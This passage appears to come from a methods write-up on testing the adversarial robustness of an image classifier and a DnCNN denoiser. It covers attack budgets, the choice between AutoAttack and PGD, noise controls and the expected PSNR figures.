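| Attack | AutoAttack | PGD with 100 steps and ten random starts, keeping the worst result |
| Sweep | 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128/255 | RMS 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10/255 |

The classifier's budget of 8/255 is based mainly on convention. Some attacked images no longer fit their labels at that budget, so the test is best for comparing models that score well below 90%. A tester who also wants to measure l2 robustness should run a separate test at 0.5.

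AutoAttack gives stable results but is slow. For one large CIFAR-10 network, Croce and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.016 points across random seeds, but each run took 11.8 hours on one GPU. A practical compromise is to use the whole test set at 8/255 and 1,000 images at each of the other budgets in the sweep, where the standard error is then at most 1.6 points. The last budget, 128/255, is just over half the pixel range, so accuracy there must be no higher than chance.

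For the denoiser, the Gaussian noise and the perturbation together never exceed 25/255 at the main budget of 5/255, so the control is Gaussian noise of 25/255 with no perturbation. At larger budgets, the total can exceed the training range, so each of those results needs its own control with Gaussian noise at the higher total. Each attack step should move the image by an RMS of 1/255 in the direction of the gradient. This is twice $\varepsilon/\sqrt T$ for 100 steps at the main budget, which leaves some margin for steps that cancel.

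Yan and colleagues' results are a rough guide to what to expect. Their ordinary DnCNN scored 29.16 dB on the control and 24.26 dB after only five attack steps. If a similar network scores much above 24 dB on similar photographs after 100 steps, the tester should suspect the attack first and measure how much of the 5/255 budget it used.
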